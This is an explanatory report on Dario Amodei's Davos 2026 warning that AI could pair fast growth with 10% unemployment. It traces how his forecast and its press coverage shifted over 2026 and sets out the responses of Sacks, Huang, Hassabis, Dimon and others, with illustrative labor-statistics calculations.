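# Dario Amodei's Davos 2026 warning that AI could bring 10% unemployment

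## What Amodei said at Davos on 20 January 2026

Dario Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. On 20 January 2026, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, he told the Wall Street Journal that AI could bring economic growth of 5 to 10% and 10% unemployment at the same time. He added that he saw no awareness of the scale of what was coming. Employers usually want more workers when the economy grows rapidly, so this combination would be unusual.

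Before Anthropic, Amodei was a vice president of research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He left with his sister Daniela and other colleagues who, according to Fortune (2026), thought OpenAI was not focusing enough on safety. Anthropic earns most of its money selling AI to businesses.

The interview took place at Journal House. Big Technology's *Davos Dispatch* explains that countries and companies rent chalets and hotels in Davos for the week for panels and dinners, and that media companies, including the Journal, run houses of their own. Emma Tucker, the Journal's editor-in-chief, asked most of the questions. Amodei had just come from a panel with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and he spoke to Bloomberg the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) led with his comparison of those sales to arming North Korea with nuclear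 weapons. Axios' *Trump, AI at Davos* (2026) describes a meeting preoccupied with AI and with Donald Trump, who was about to arrive demanding Greenland.

The fullest written record of the interview is a machine-made transcript in Chiang's *Read With Me*, a page on a personal website. The transcript garbles some names and idioms, for example turning a boiling frog into a "fraud". Its main economic passages agree with the quotations that PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Could Increase Both Economic Growth and Unemployment* took from the Journal's video clip, and with the extract from the Journal's report in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Government Should Help Ensure AI's Economic Upside Is Shared* (2026).

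Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4.5, had won over many programmers who used Claude Code, a tool that lets the model carry out whole programming jobs. That month Anthropic had also released Claude Cowork, which does the same for office tasks such as organizing folders and summarizing information. Amodei told Tucker that within about a day, Cowork's use was around four times that of any earlier Anthropic release by most measures. Six days after the interview, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) called the new model and tools the talk of Silicon Valley and corporate executives.

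Amodei said Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year, from roughly $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and warned that he was rounding. The $10 billion is probably an annualized rate, meaning current sales projected over twelve months, since that rate was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Chiang's notes.

Tucker also raised the widespread expectation that Anthropic would go public in 2026. Amodei would not commit to a listing, but said the industry needs a great deal of capital and private markets can supply only so much. In February Anthropic announced a $30 billion fundraise at a valuation of $380 billion, and by September Fortune had run a headline describing the company as heading towards a $2 trillion listing. Amodei was forecasting the effects of a product he sells, in a year when his company needed investors to believe in it.

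### What the two percentages measure

A country's labor force is everyone who has a job or is actively looking for one. The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force without a job. Someone who has given up looking for work is outside the labor force, as Wichita State University explains, and so does not count as unemployed. When people give up looking, the participation rate, which is the share of adults in the labor force, falls. The US figures come from a survey of households, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics, part of the Department of Labor, announces them early each month.

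OpenStax, a publisher of free textbooks, calculates US labor force participation and unemployment rates for November 2021. Of 262.0 million adults, 155.2 million had jobs and 6.9 million were looking for work. The labor force was therefore 162.1 million, the participation rate 61.8% and the unemployment rate 4.2%. At 10% unemployment, the same labor force would include about 16.2 million unemployed people, 9.3 million more than the actual number.

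The same figures show how a country could lose many jobs to AI without reaching 10% unemployment. If 5 million of those workers had lost their jobs and stopped looking for work, they would no longer have counted as part of the labor force. The unemployment rate would have risen only to 4.4%, while the participation rate would have dropped to 59.9%.

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what an economy produces. GDP growth here means its yearly percentage rise after removing inflation, although the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US figures, points out that the percentage in the news can also be a change from the previous quarter. BEA's *GDP Education* (2020) gives US growth of 2.9% for 2018. An economy growing at that rate doubles in about 24 years, compared with 14 years at 5% and a little over seven at 10%.

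### The argument in the order he made it

Tucker opened by asking whether businesses and governments were doing enough to prepare for AI's impact. Amodei said no. He had watched the field for 15 years and worked in it for ten, and he said that every three to six months the media swing from believing AI will change everything to believing it is a bubble. Meanwhile, the models have improved along a smooth exponential curve, which he called a "Moore's law for intelligence", after the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years.

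Amodei saw a similar swing in opinion about whether AI is good or bad, from worry in 2023 and 2024 to enthusiasm in 2025 and now back to worry. He said his own view had not changed. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* had imagined AI curing cancer and bringing economic development to places that had missed it, and he still believed that. He was now writing about the risks in a new essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, which came out on 26 January and ran to 20,000 words (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*).

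Amodei gave the economy as one example of what could go wrong. He said the "signature" of the technology is a world with very high GDP growth and "potentially also very high unemployment and inequality". He said people associate growth with "lots of jobs for everyone" because the two went together in the past, but no earlier technology was as disruptive. Growth of "five or 10%" alongside 10% unemployment was "not logically inconsistent at all", he said, though it had never happened before.

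He illustrated this with his own company, where some engineering leads had told him they no longer write code and only edit what Claude produces. If that continues, software becomes cheap, "maybe essentially free". An app for a single meeting might cost a few cents to make, and nobody would need to spread the cost of a program over millions of users. He argued that this would bring growth, but also that "whole careers", built up over decades, may no longer exist.

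Immediately afterwards, according to the transcript, Amodei said he thought people could deal with this and adjust to it, then said he did not see "an awareness at all" of what is coming or its magnitude. The extract from the Journal's report posted on Slashdot includes the second remark but leaves out the first. In the transcript, he was complaining about a lack of preparation for something he thought society could handle.

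Tucker asked how a society might organize itself in such a world, and Amodei offered three steps. The first is to measure the change. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index, then about a year old, which tracks what people use Claude for, in which industries and places, and how far Claude is automating tasks (doing them in place of a worker) or augmenting them (helping a worker do them). Amodei said any policy would be blind without such measurement. The second step is to help people adapt, either by using AI in their current job or by moving to another one. He expected more jobs in the physical world and fewer in cognitive work, meaning management, professional, sales and office work, because robotics is advancing more slowly. The third is "some role for government" in distributing the gains. He thought a much larger economy would provide the money, and that this was a time to worry less about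 discouraging growth and more about sharing it.

### The "zeroth world"

Near the end of the interview, a woman in the audience asked what responsibility AI companies have towards countries and people left behind. Amodei answered that he worried about gaps between rich and poor countries and within individual countries. He said Anthropic's start-up customers were adopting AI very quickly and its large traditional customers much more slowly, and that its data showed similarly uneven adoption across American states.

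Amodei said the "nightmare" would be a "zeroth world country" (a play on "first world" and "third world") of about 10 million people, with some 7 million in Silicon Valley and the other 3 million scattered elsewhere. Its economy would decouple from everyone else's and might grow by 50% while overall growth was 10%. He called such a world dystopian and asked how growth could reach Mississippi as well as Silicon Valley.

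He offered no model behind these figures. If the output of the 10 million people grew by 50% a year and everyone else's stayed flat, the group would already have to produce a fifth of the economy for overall growth to be 10%. Growth would then rise to nearly 14% in the second year, because the group's share of the economy would have grown. The figures are best read as a rough illustration of extreme inequality.

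The scenario is also a separate problem from 10% unemployment, and either could happen without the other. Everyone outside the enclave could have a job and still fall far behind. Amodei thought government would have to act on both problems. He said that ideology "won't survive reality" and that people of both parties would come round to his view, "if not next year, the year after". This forecast about opinion was the only one he dated in his economic remarks to Tucker.

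### A possibility with no date or probability

The fact that high growth and high unemployment are not logically inconsistent is little evidence that they will happen. Amodei was firmer about growth than about jobs. He said the technology is "going to" bring very high growth but only "potentially" high unemployment, and he began his numerical example with "we could have". He gave no date or probability for 10% unemployment, and he did not say whether he meant a brief spike or a lasting condition. He also named no country, though most listeners probably thought of the United States. His growth figure was imprecise too. Reports turned "five or 10%" into a range of 5% to 10%, which is a natural reading, but the top of that range is twice the bottom.

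Amodei may also be using "unemployment" loosely. According to an unsigned summary of the Bloomberg interview, *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026), he predicted fast growth with high "unemployment or underemployment". An underemployed person, such as a former analyst who works a few shifts a week in a shop, counts as employed. If that is the outcome Amodei has in mind, much of it would not show up in the unemployment rate.

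This makes the statement hard to test. Even five years of 4% unemployment would not refute it. It would be false only if fast growth and 10% unemployment could not occur together, and whether they can depends as much on economic theory as on the monthly figures.

Amodei did give a timeframe that week for a different prediction. On the panel with Hassabis, the moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, reminded him of his 2025 prediction that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go within one to five years. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he replied that he had "about the same view" and would stick with that timeframe. Half of those jobs could disappear with unemployment well below 10% if the people who would have held them found other work or stopped looking, since the unemployment rate counts neither group.

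### How reports hardened the claim

Some coverage kept Amodei's cautious wording, but some did not. The headlines on PYMNTS and on the Journal's online report, as Slashdot reproduced it, say that AI "could" raise unemployment and that government "should" help share the gains. Fortune (2026) wrote three days later that Amodei had said 50% of white-collar jobs "would disappear within five years", omitting both "could" and "entry-level". The article also reported him as saying that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year. On the panel, he had said that it "might" be six to 12 months before a model does "most, maybe all" of what software engineers do.

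*Anthropic CEO Warns of 10–20% Unemployment Alongside GDP Growth at Davos* (2026), a brief dated 22 January, gives a different unemployment figure, a range that does not appear in the Journal interview. Amodei had given the same range eight months earlier in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), where he said unemployment could reach it within one to five years. On the November 2021 figures, 10% unemployment would mean 16 million people out of work, and 20% would mean 32 million.

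Amodei's "zeroth world" remark was also misreported. PYMNTS placed all 10 million people in the United States, which Amodei had not done. *Anthropic CEO Sounds Alarm* (Harvey, 2026) quoted the growth and unemployment figures correctly but described the 10 million as "tech workers". Seven million is close to the population of the San Francisco Bay Area, including children and retirees, so Amodei was more likely thinking of a region than an occupation.

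## How the forecast changed between 2025 and late 2026

The 10% unemployment rate Amodei mentioned at Davos was the low end of the 10–20% range Axios reported on 28 May 2025. Axios also reported his forecast that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He has since repeated the entry-level forecast at least four times, with the same number and nearly the same deadline, but he has mostly stopped giving an unemployment rate.

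### The statements in order

Axios gives the two figures in its own words, summarizing what Amodei said. It quotes him directly on a scenario in which cancer is cured, "the economy grows at 10% a year" and "20% of people don't have jobs". He presumably meant a 20% unemployment rate, since about 41% of American adults had no job even in November 2021. So he was already pairing very fast growth with very high unemployment well before Davos, where his unemployment figure was lower, at 10%.

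In the same interview, he made a shorter-range forecast that businesses would shift from using AI mainly to help workers towards using it to replace them in "as little as a couple of years or less", which would mean by about May 2027.

In November 2025 Amodei appeared on the CBS program *60 Minutes*. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and make unemployment spike within five years, but this time the forecast included no unemployment rate. His words on camera were milder. He said that "without intervention" it was hard to imagine there would not be "some significant job impact".

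At Davos in January 2026, Amodei gave the two parts of his forecast separately. On a panel with Demis Hassabis, he stood by his prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In a Wall Street Journal interview, he said unemployment could reach 10% but gave no date.

Six days later, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei recalled predicting that AI "could displace" half of these jobs in one to five years. He complained that some people had overlooked the time range and thought he was describing the present. He agreed that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. In a footnote he wrote more firmly that AI "will disrupt" half of the jobs, but "disrupt" is vaguer than "wipe out", since a job can change a great deal and still exist. His discussion of jobs includes no unemployment rate, but it does include a growth rate of 10–20% a year,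 double what he had told the Journal.

Amodei also explains in the essay why the window is so wide. He thought AI capable of doing most or all jobs might be only one or two years away, but that it would take longer to spread into ordinary work.

Amodei sounded quite different on 5 May 2026, at a Manhattan press briefing on financial services with Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase. He invoked the Jevons effect, in which a fall in the cost of a product raises demand so much that producers use more of the input needed to make it. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026) noted in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that Amodei qualified this almost at once, saying that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and that a system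 under unusual strain may suffer "this big disruption".

By June he was gloomier again, writing in a policy essay of "significant enduring job loss" that "may be an intrinsic property of the technology". Business Today (2026) quotes the sentence only from "AI still causes" onward, so he was probably describing what might happen if milder measures fail. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026) likewise reports that his call for a basic income was conditional on AI permanently reducing the demand for labor. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) makes a more guarded claim, that "some amount of displacement, though we cannot say how much" may be intrinsic. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei wrote in his essay that he was not trying to be a "prophet of doom" and wanted policymakers and companies to have time to adapt.

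Also in June, Bloomberg released a long television interview with him. According to a transcript site's summary, titled *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* (2026), he still expected AI to eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years and again described a future of fast growth and high unemployment.

Some later coverage recycles older remarks. A video released on 16 May 2026 shows Amodei predicting high growth with high unemployment, but the interview took place in January, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO警告：AI将导致高GDP增长与高失业率并存的社会新常态* (2026). It therefore doesn't reverse what he said beside Dimon 11 days before the video came out. The warning that Puri (2026) reported on 25 November, in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, also appears to be older. Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO makes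 shocking admission about AI* had carried the phrase "serious employment crisis" by April and credited it to a Fox News interview. The same month's talk of Amodei proposing immersive video games for people who lose their jobs to AI comes from a Wall Street Journal profile and concerns an idea he reportedly floated years ago at OpenAI, according to Thakker (2026), in *Amodei Video Games for AI Job Losses*.

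Amodei's December statement is new but gives no figure. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), a brief second-hand report dated 7 December, says he thought risks to employment could limit how fast the United States introduces AI, and that he opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

| Date | Occasion | Jobs lost | Unemployment | Deadline | Certainty |
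|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Axios interview | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | 10–20% | One to five years | "Could" |
| November 2025 | *60 Minutes* | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | A spike, no figure | Within five years | "Could", without intervention |
| 20 January 2026 | Davos, Journal interview | No figure | 10% | None | "Could" |
| 20 January 2026 | Davos, panel with Hassabis | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | No figure | One to five years | "About the same view" |
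| 26 January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | No figure | One to five years | "Could" in the text, "will disrupt" in a footnote |
| 5 May 2026 | Briefing with Dimon | No figure | No figure | None | Hopeful, with a warning about speed |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg interview | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs | High, no figure | One to five years | Still expects it |
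| June 2026 | Policy essay | "Significant enduring job loss" | No figure | None | "May be" intrinsic |
| December 2026 | Remarks in EconoTimes | No figure | No figure | None | Job risks "could" slow deployment |

### Whether 10% was a retreat from 10–20%

Amodei's 10% unemployment figure at Davos was probably an illustration rather than a softer forecast, although it is half the rate in the scenario he had described to Axios. He told the panel the same day that his view had not changed. In the Journal interview, he used the numbers to argue that fast growth and high unemployment are logically compatible, and 10% supports that argument as well as 20% does. His growth figures also varied, from 10% in May 2025 to "five or 10%" at Davos and 10–20% in the essay six days later, and it would be odd to treat them as revisions of a forecast.

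The more important change is that Amodei's later statements no longer include the unemployment figure. The remaining forecast, about half of entry-level white-collar jobs and a deadline, is harder to check than the one he made in May 2025. The government's regular employment figures do not separate entry-level jobs from senior ones, and people can argue over whether a "disrupted" job counts as lost. Amodei may have decided that the unemployment rate was too hard to predict.

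He has also said more about how long the damage might last. Reports from both 2025 interviews used the word "spike", which sounds temporary, but in June 2026 he was considering enduring job loss. This was only a change of emphasis, since the January essay had already raised the possibility of a lasting "underclass" of unemployed or very badly paid people.

Counted from the first interview, Amodei's window of one to five years runs from May 2026 to 28 May 2030. US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. That is far below 10%, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because the window is still open. Amodei gave the same range of one to five years in an interview that came out in June 2026. If the count restarts each time he repeats the forecast, the deadline is already 2031 and will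 keep moving. May 2030 is a fairer deadline because he said at Davos that he was sticking with his 2025 timeframe.

### Whether losing half of entry-level jobs would bring 10% unemployment

The original report put the loss of entry-level jobs and the rise in unemployment in one sentence, as though one would cause the other. A rough calculation shows that a lot would have to go wrong for the loss of entry-level jobs to cause that rise.

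This estimate is based on figures from November 2021, when the unemployment rate was the same as in June 2026. The first assumption is that 60% of the 155.2 million people in work, about 93 million, have white-collar jobs, which is roughly the proportion in official surveys. For the entry-level share, the assumptions are that a career lasts 40 years, that white-collar workers are spread evenly across it, and that "entry-level" means the first few years. In the scenario, half of these entry-level jobs disappear, everyone who loses one keeps looking for work, and nobody else's job is affected.

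| Years of a career counted as entry-level | Entry-level white-collar jobs | Jobs lost | Unemployment if nobody finds other work | Unemployment if half find other work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.6 million | 5.8 million | 7.8% | 6.1% |
| 8 | 18.6 million | 9.3 million | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| 12 | 27.9 million | 14.0 million | 12.9% | 8.6% |
| 22 | 51.2 million | 25.6 million | 20.1% | 12.2% |

If entry-level means the first five years of a career, unemployment rises to 7.8%. The definition has to cover the first eight years for unemployment to reach 10%, and the first 22 years for it to reach 20%, which would include people in their forties. The first part of the 2025 forecast can therefore produce the bottom of the 10–20% range, but not the top, and only if "entry-level" is defined broadly and nobody finds other work.

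If half of the 9.3 million in the eight-year case gave up looking for work, the official rate would be only 7.3%.

Amodei may have meant wider job losses. Axios said jobs could be eliminated across technology, finance, law and consulting, "especially" entry-level ones, so some senior jobs would disappear too. People without wages also spend less, so shop and restaurant workers could lose their jobs. Either effect would push unemployment above the figures in the table, but the article includes no calculation linking the two halves of the forecast.

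Speed also makes a large difference. Losing 9.3 million jobs over five years means about 155,000 a month, compared with about 776,000 a month over one year. The assumption that nobody finds other work is much more believable over 12 months than over 60. Unemployment of 10% from this cause alone is therefore plausible near the early end of Amodei's window and rather implausible if the losses are spread over all five years.

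### Why he sounded more hopeful in May 2026

Three weeks after the briefing with Dimon, Rogelberg (2026) wrote in *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* that the two chief executives were admitting they had been wrong. Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic impact, but Rogelberg quotes no such admission from Amodei, only the remark about automating 90% of a job.

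Amodei had already used the same numbers in the January essay to describe the history of farming. When machines did 90% of the work, farmers could do ten times as much of the other 10%, and they prospered. Later the machines did nearly everything, farm employment collapsed, and people moved to factories and then offices. He wrote that AI might follow roughly the same course but that he "would bet pretty strongly against it". Beside Dimon, he gave only the hopeful middle part of this account, along with his warning about speed.

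Lichtenberg suggested that either Amodei had changed his mind because of new evidence or talk of a bloodbath had become too socially and politically damaging.

Some of the evidence that could have changed Amodei's mind came from his own company. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay based on 18 months of the company's research. He found no material rise in US unemployment from AI and did not expect one within a year, according to Lichtenberg. Amodei may well have known the gist of this by May. But he had already agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet, so a steady unemployment rate should not have surprised him. At the briefing he drew on arguments by the economists Alex Imas and Torsten Slok, and the published account does not mention him citing any labor data.

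There is more evidence for commercial and political pressure, but it is circumstantial. Angelo's *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better* (2026) reported that in April OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric amid personal attacks on them. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Pentagon. On 1 June it filed confidentially for a stock market listing, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), and Gizmodo, relaying a CNBC report, said the company expected to tell investors that public hostility to AI was a key risk. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) connected the softer tone across the industry to both the planned listings and the hostility. The setting probably mattered too, because Anthropic was presenting its work for banks, and few banks want a supplier's launch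 to focus on layoffs.

The dates are evidence against any lasting change, whatever the motive. A photo caption in Lichtenberg's July article dates the Bloomberg interview to 30 April, five days before the briefing. The time stamps in *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut* place Amodei's forecast about half of entry-level jobs 13 seconds before his argument about automating 90% of a job, so he was evidently comfortable making both points together. Later in May his co-founder Chris Olah told a conference at the Vatican that there was a "real possibility" of AI displacing labor "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026).

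Amodei's essay on lasting job loss then appeared about ten days after Anthropic filed for its listing, when a chief executive trying to reassure investors had good reason to say nothing. Investors might not have minded, since a claim that Claude can do half of entry-level office work also suggests how much revenue Claude could bring in. Most likely, he chose a more hopeful emphasis for an audience of bankers and journalists but kept the same forecast. He was still warning about jobs in December, when Anthropic's shares were trading above their $83 offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026).

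## How officials, rival executives and commentators answered

Few executives at Davos shared Amodei's forecast about jobs, but several prominent attendees agreed that the world was unprepared. Most of them debated whether AI would create more jobs than it destroys and did not address the 10% unemployment figure. Over the following months, critics accused Amodei of frightening the public and using fear to sell his product.

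### Davos week

Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, had more than a dozen meetings with senior executives that week. *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout* (Shontell, 2026) reported opinions ranging from AI replacing all jobs to job growth over the next decade. One unnamed Big Tech executive called AI a human "substitute" that would take over almost every job in turn. The head of an Asian technology company expected jobs to fall steeply over the next few years and then rise steeply. That path could easily include a period of 10% unemployment, so someone can be optimistic about the decade and still agree with Amodei about the next few years.

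Fortune's AI editor had the impression that few senior executives agreed with Amodei. Kahn (2026), in *At Davos, CEOs said AI isn’t coming for jobs as fast as*, quotes Ravi Kumar, head of the IT services company Cognizant, as saying it was hiring more graduates than ever. Raj Sharma of the accounting firm EY said AI had opened a $6 billion market in tax work for mid-sized companies "without firing a single employee". Both firms sell AI services, and either could grow even if its industry shrank.

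David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Shontell that the worry was greatly overblown given current job numbers. He had answered Amodei more directly in June 2025, saying, "I don't think we're going to have 20% unemployment." According to CNN's Struyk, Sacks thought AI could replace parts of a job much more easily than a whole job. He also did not expect a "giant wave of unemployment," so he would presumably reject a 10% forecast too.

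Demis Hassabis disagreed with Amodei mainly about timing. On their panel, he said he expected AI to follow the usual pattern of new technologies for about the next five years, with some jobs disappearing and new, perhaps better ones appearing. He did expect AI to start affecting internships and junior jobs in 2026, and thought he could already feel a slowdown in hiring. He called the period after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with all the cognitive abilities of a person, "uncharted territory", and gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of the decade. Amodei replied that they might be saying the same thing with different timelines. Hassabis also said, according to the World Economic Forum transcript, that nowhere near enough work was being done to prepare for the effects, and that he was constantly surprised by how few economists were studying them.

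Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that run AI, was much more optimistic when he spoke on 21 January, the day after Amodei. He said that building data centers would bring plumbers, electricians and construction workers "six-figure salaries", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says Plumbers in Demand as AI Upends Job Market* (2026). Amodei also expected more work in the physical world and less in offices, but Huang's other argument contradicts him. Huang distinguished the tasks in a job from its purpose, which for nurses is to care for people. When AI takes over their charting and note-taking, he argued, nurses can care for more patients, so hospitals do better and "hire more nurses", according to Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*.

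Jamie Dimon, the JPMorgan Chase chief, was closer to Amodei. He said AI would eliminate some jobs and "probably" add others, but that it "may go too fast for society". He gave the example of the two million commercial truck drivers in the United States. According to Computer Weekly, he thought that if driverless trucks replaced them all at once, people earning $150,000 a year might find their next job paid $25,000, and there would be civil unrest. Fortune (2026) reported that he would welcome government bans on replacing masses of workers with AI. In February, Dimon said he had not been talking about banning layoffs.

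Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, called AI "a tsunami hitting the labor market". She said it would enhance, transform or eliminate 60% of jobs in advanced economies. In remarks quoted by Arise TV, she added that AI had already enhanced one job in ten, and that total employment "seems to slightly increase" because people in those jobs earn more and spend more locally. She was most concerned about young people, because AI tends to eliminate the tasks that make up entry-level jobs. Fortune (2026) quotes her as saying "Wake up. AI is for real," and like Amodei, she thought leaders were not paying enough attention.

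### The objection that the data do not show it

Sacks was right about the data in January. On the panel with Hassabis, Zanny Minton Beddoes said US unemployment had risen a little, but that the studies she had seen attributed this to excessive hiring after the pandemic. Amodei largely agreed and saw only the very beginnings of an effect, in software. He granted that workers can adapt, but worried that AI would improve so fast that it "will overwhelm our ability to adapt".

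By the summer, some of the best evidence for this objection came from Anthropic, including McCrory's finding that AI had not materially raised US unemployment. Fortune (2026) added that there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people. According to *Daniela Amodei on AI job displacement*, Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, said in June that replacing workers was a "tiny, tiny, tiny fraction" of what AI was doing and happened mostly in customer support jobs overseas. Losing those jobs would not raise US unemployment. She added that the situation could "absolutely" change.

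The two sides therefore mostly agree about the present. A calm labor market in 2026 makes the early end of Amodei's one-to-five-year window less likely, but it is weaker evidence about 2030, especially if the losses come suddenly. Fortune (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate from earlier in the year that AI was helping to eliminate a net 11,000 jobs a month in the most affected industries. If losses build up gradually, that figure would have to be about 14 times as high for Amodei's forecast to come true over five years, based on the estimate given earlier of 155,000 a month.

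Amodei's forecasting record is a better reason for doubt. In 2025 he projected that AI could be writing up to 90% of code by the end of the year. Kahn reports that this seems to have come true at Anthropic, but that the share at other software companies was between 25% and 40%. Amodei was right about what the technology could do but overestimated how quickly other companies would use it. His jobs forecast also depends on how quickly companies adopt AI, so its deadline may well be too early even if he is right about the direction.

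Huang's favorite precedent is radiology. About ten years ago the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete. AI is now used in nearly every part of the field, yet there is still a shortage of radiologists, and Hinton has admitted to putting too much weight on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"*. In July Huang called the story of AI destroying jobs "exactly backwards", but he explained this with a milder claim that Amodei could accept, that automating tasks "doesn't necessarily eliminate jobs".

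If Amodei's comparison with farming holds, radiology may still be at the stage where automation makes workers more productive. In a longer cut of his June interview with Bloomberg's Emily Chang, he described early signs of the next stage at Anthropic, where it was better to let the AI "just do the thing" for some engineers' work. He also said he did not know whether disruption or adjustment would prevail. A brilliant computer scientist mistook one of radiologists' tasks for their whole job, but that doesn't show that every job contains something AI will never do.

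### The objection that the warning does harm

Sacks's main concern at Davos was pessimism about AI. In a conversation with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, he cited a survey published by Stanford University in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI would do more good than harm. He worried that a "fit of pessimism" would produce 1,200 different state laws and that the United States could "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*).

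Huang has made a similar case, and his tone has sharpened. Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering* (2026) reported that in March, when asked about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, he said "warning is good, scaring is less good". By May he was calling it "ridiculous" to scare people with talk of AI eliminating 50% of entry-level jobs, and said that chief executives who make such claims have a "God complex". Fortune (2026) noted that he named nobody, but the 50% figure is Amodei's. In July he told Axios (2026) that overreaction could slow the adoption of AI and weaken America's competitive edge.

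In August the investor Gavin Baker blamed Amodei by name for feeding public hostility to AI, and linked that hostility to opposition to new data centers. Amodei replied in a long post on X, part of which Willison (2026) reproduces. He agreed that the public's negative view of AI was a big problem but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry, with causes going back decades. He wrote that a cheerful marketing campaign would not help and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises.

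A skeptical commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that airlines learned long ago to keep the word "safety" out of their advertising, and that Amodei implies the rest of the AI industry is unsafe by constantly associating Anthropic with safety.

The Stanford figures that Sacks cited appeared in April 2025, a month before Amodei's first widely reported warning about jobs, so that warning cannot have caused the gap between the two countries. The warning may have made American pessimism worse since, but neither Sacks nor Huang offered evidence of that.

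Failing to warn people could also do harm. Minton Beddoes compared AI with globalization in the 1990s, when governments did too little for people who lost their jobs and a public backlash followed. Amodei had made a modest version of this argument to Axios in 2025, saying that workers were "already a little bit better off" if he and others managed to warn them. That depends on whether the warning is right. For example, a student who avoided radiology because of Hinton's prediction missed a career in a field that is short of workers.

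Any harm Amodei's warning does is not evidence against his forecast, because a true warning can also frighten people. The warning could also make the forecast less accurate, since fewer people will lose their jobs by 2030 if frightened voters and employers slow the adoption of AI.

### The charge of marketing

Two days after the original Axios interview, CNN's Nightcap newsletter (2025) objected that Amodei "is also a salesman". If the head of a soda company announced that soda-making technology was getting good enough to ruin the global economy, it said, people would assume that person was lying or detached from reality. The warning doubles as praise for Claude, and Amodei repeated it at Davos in the month that Anthropic released Claude Cowork.

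Sacks, who had left his White House job by August, accused Amodei of "regulatory capture", or using fear to win strict rules that only Anthropic could easily follow. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and favor smaller ones, and that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending. Kahn (2026) reports both positions in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. In 2025 Amodei had called a similar accusation, that he wanted to control the industry, an "outrageous lie", according to Lichtenberg (2025) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*.

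Amodei answered the charge of "doom marketing" in the June interview with Chang. "My message is definitely not 'doom is coming,'" he said, according to *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). He described job losses as something people "should see coming" and respond to, and complained that clips cut his remarks down to the three most alarming seconds, leaving out his uncertainty and proposed solutions. Some coverage of Davos did leave out his remark that people could adjust, which partly supports his complaint. But he has not always been as careful as he remembers, as the "will disrupt" in his January essay shows. He also put the chance of civilizational collapse at 10–25% in the June interview, so people have some reason to hear doom in his message.

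### What a self-interested speaker would say

A chief executive who only wanted to sell Claude would probably tell employers that it saves money and makes their staff more productive, and might hint that they could hire fewer people. He would have little reason to add that the country could have 10% unemployment or that government should redistribute the gains, because such remarks give politicians a reason to tax or restrict his product and workers a reason to resist it. They may not help with investors either. Business Chief's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs Reverse Stance on AI Layoffs* reported in June that financial analysts saw talk of a jobs apocalypse as a liability when courting pension funds and asset managers.

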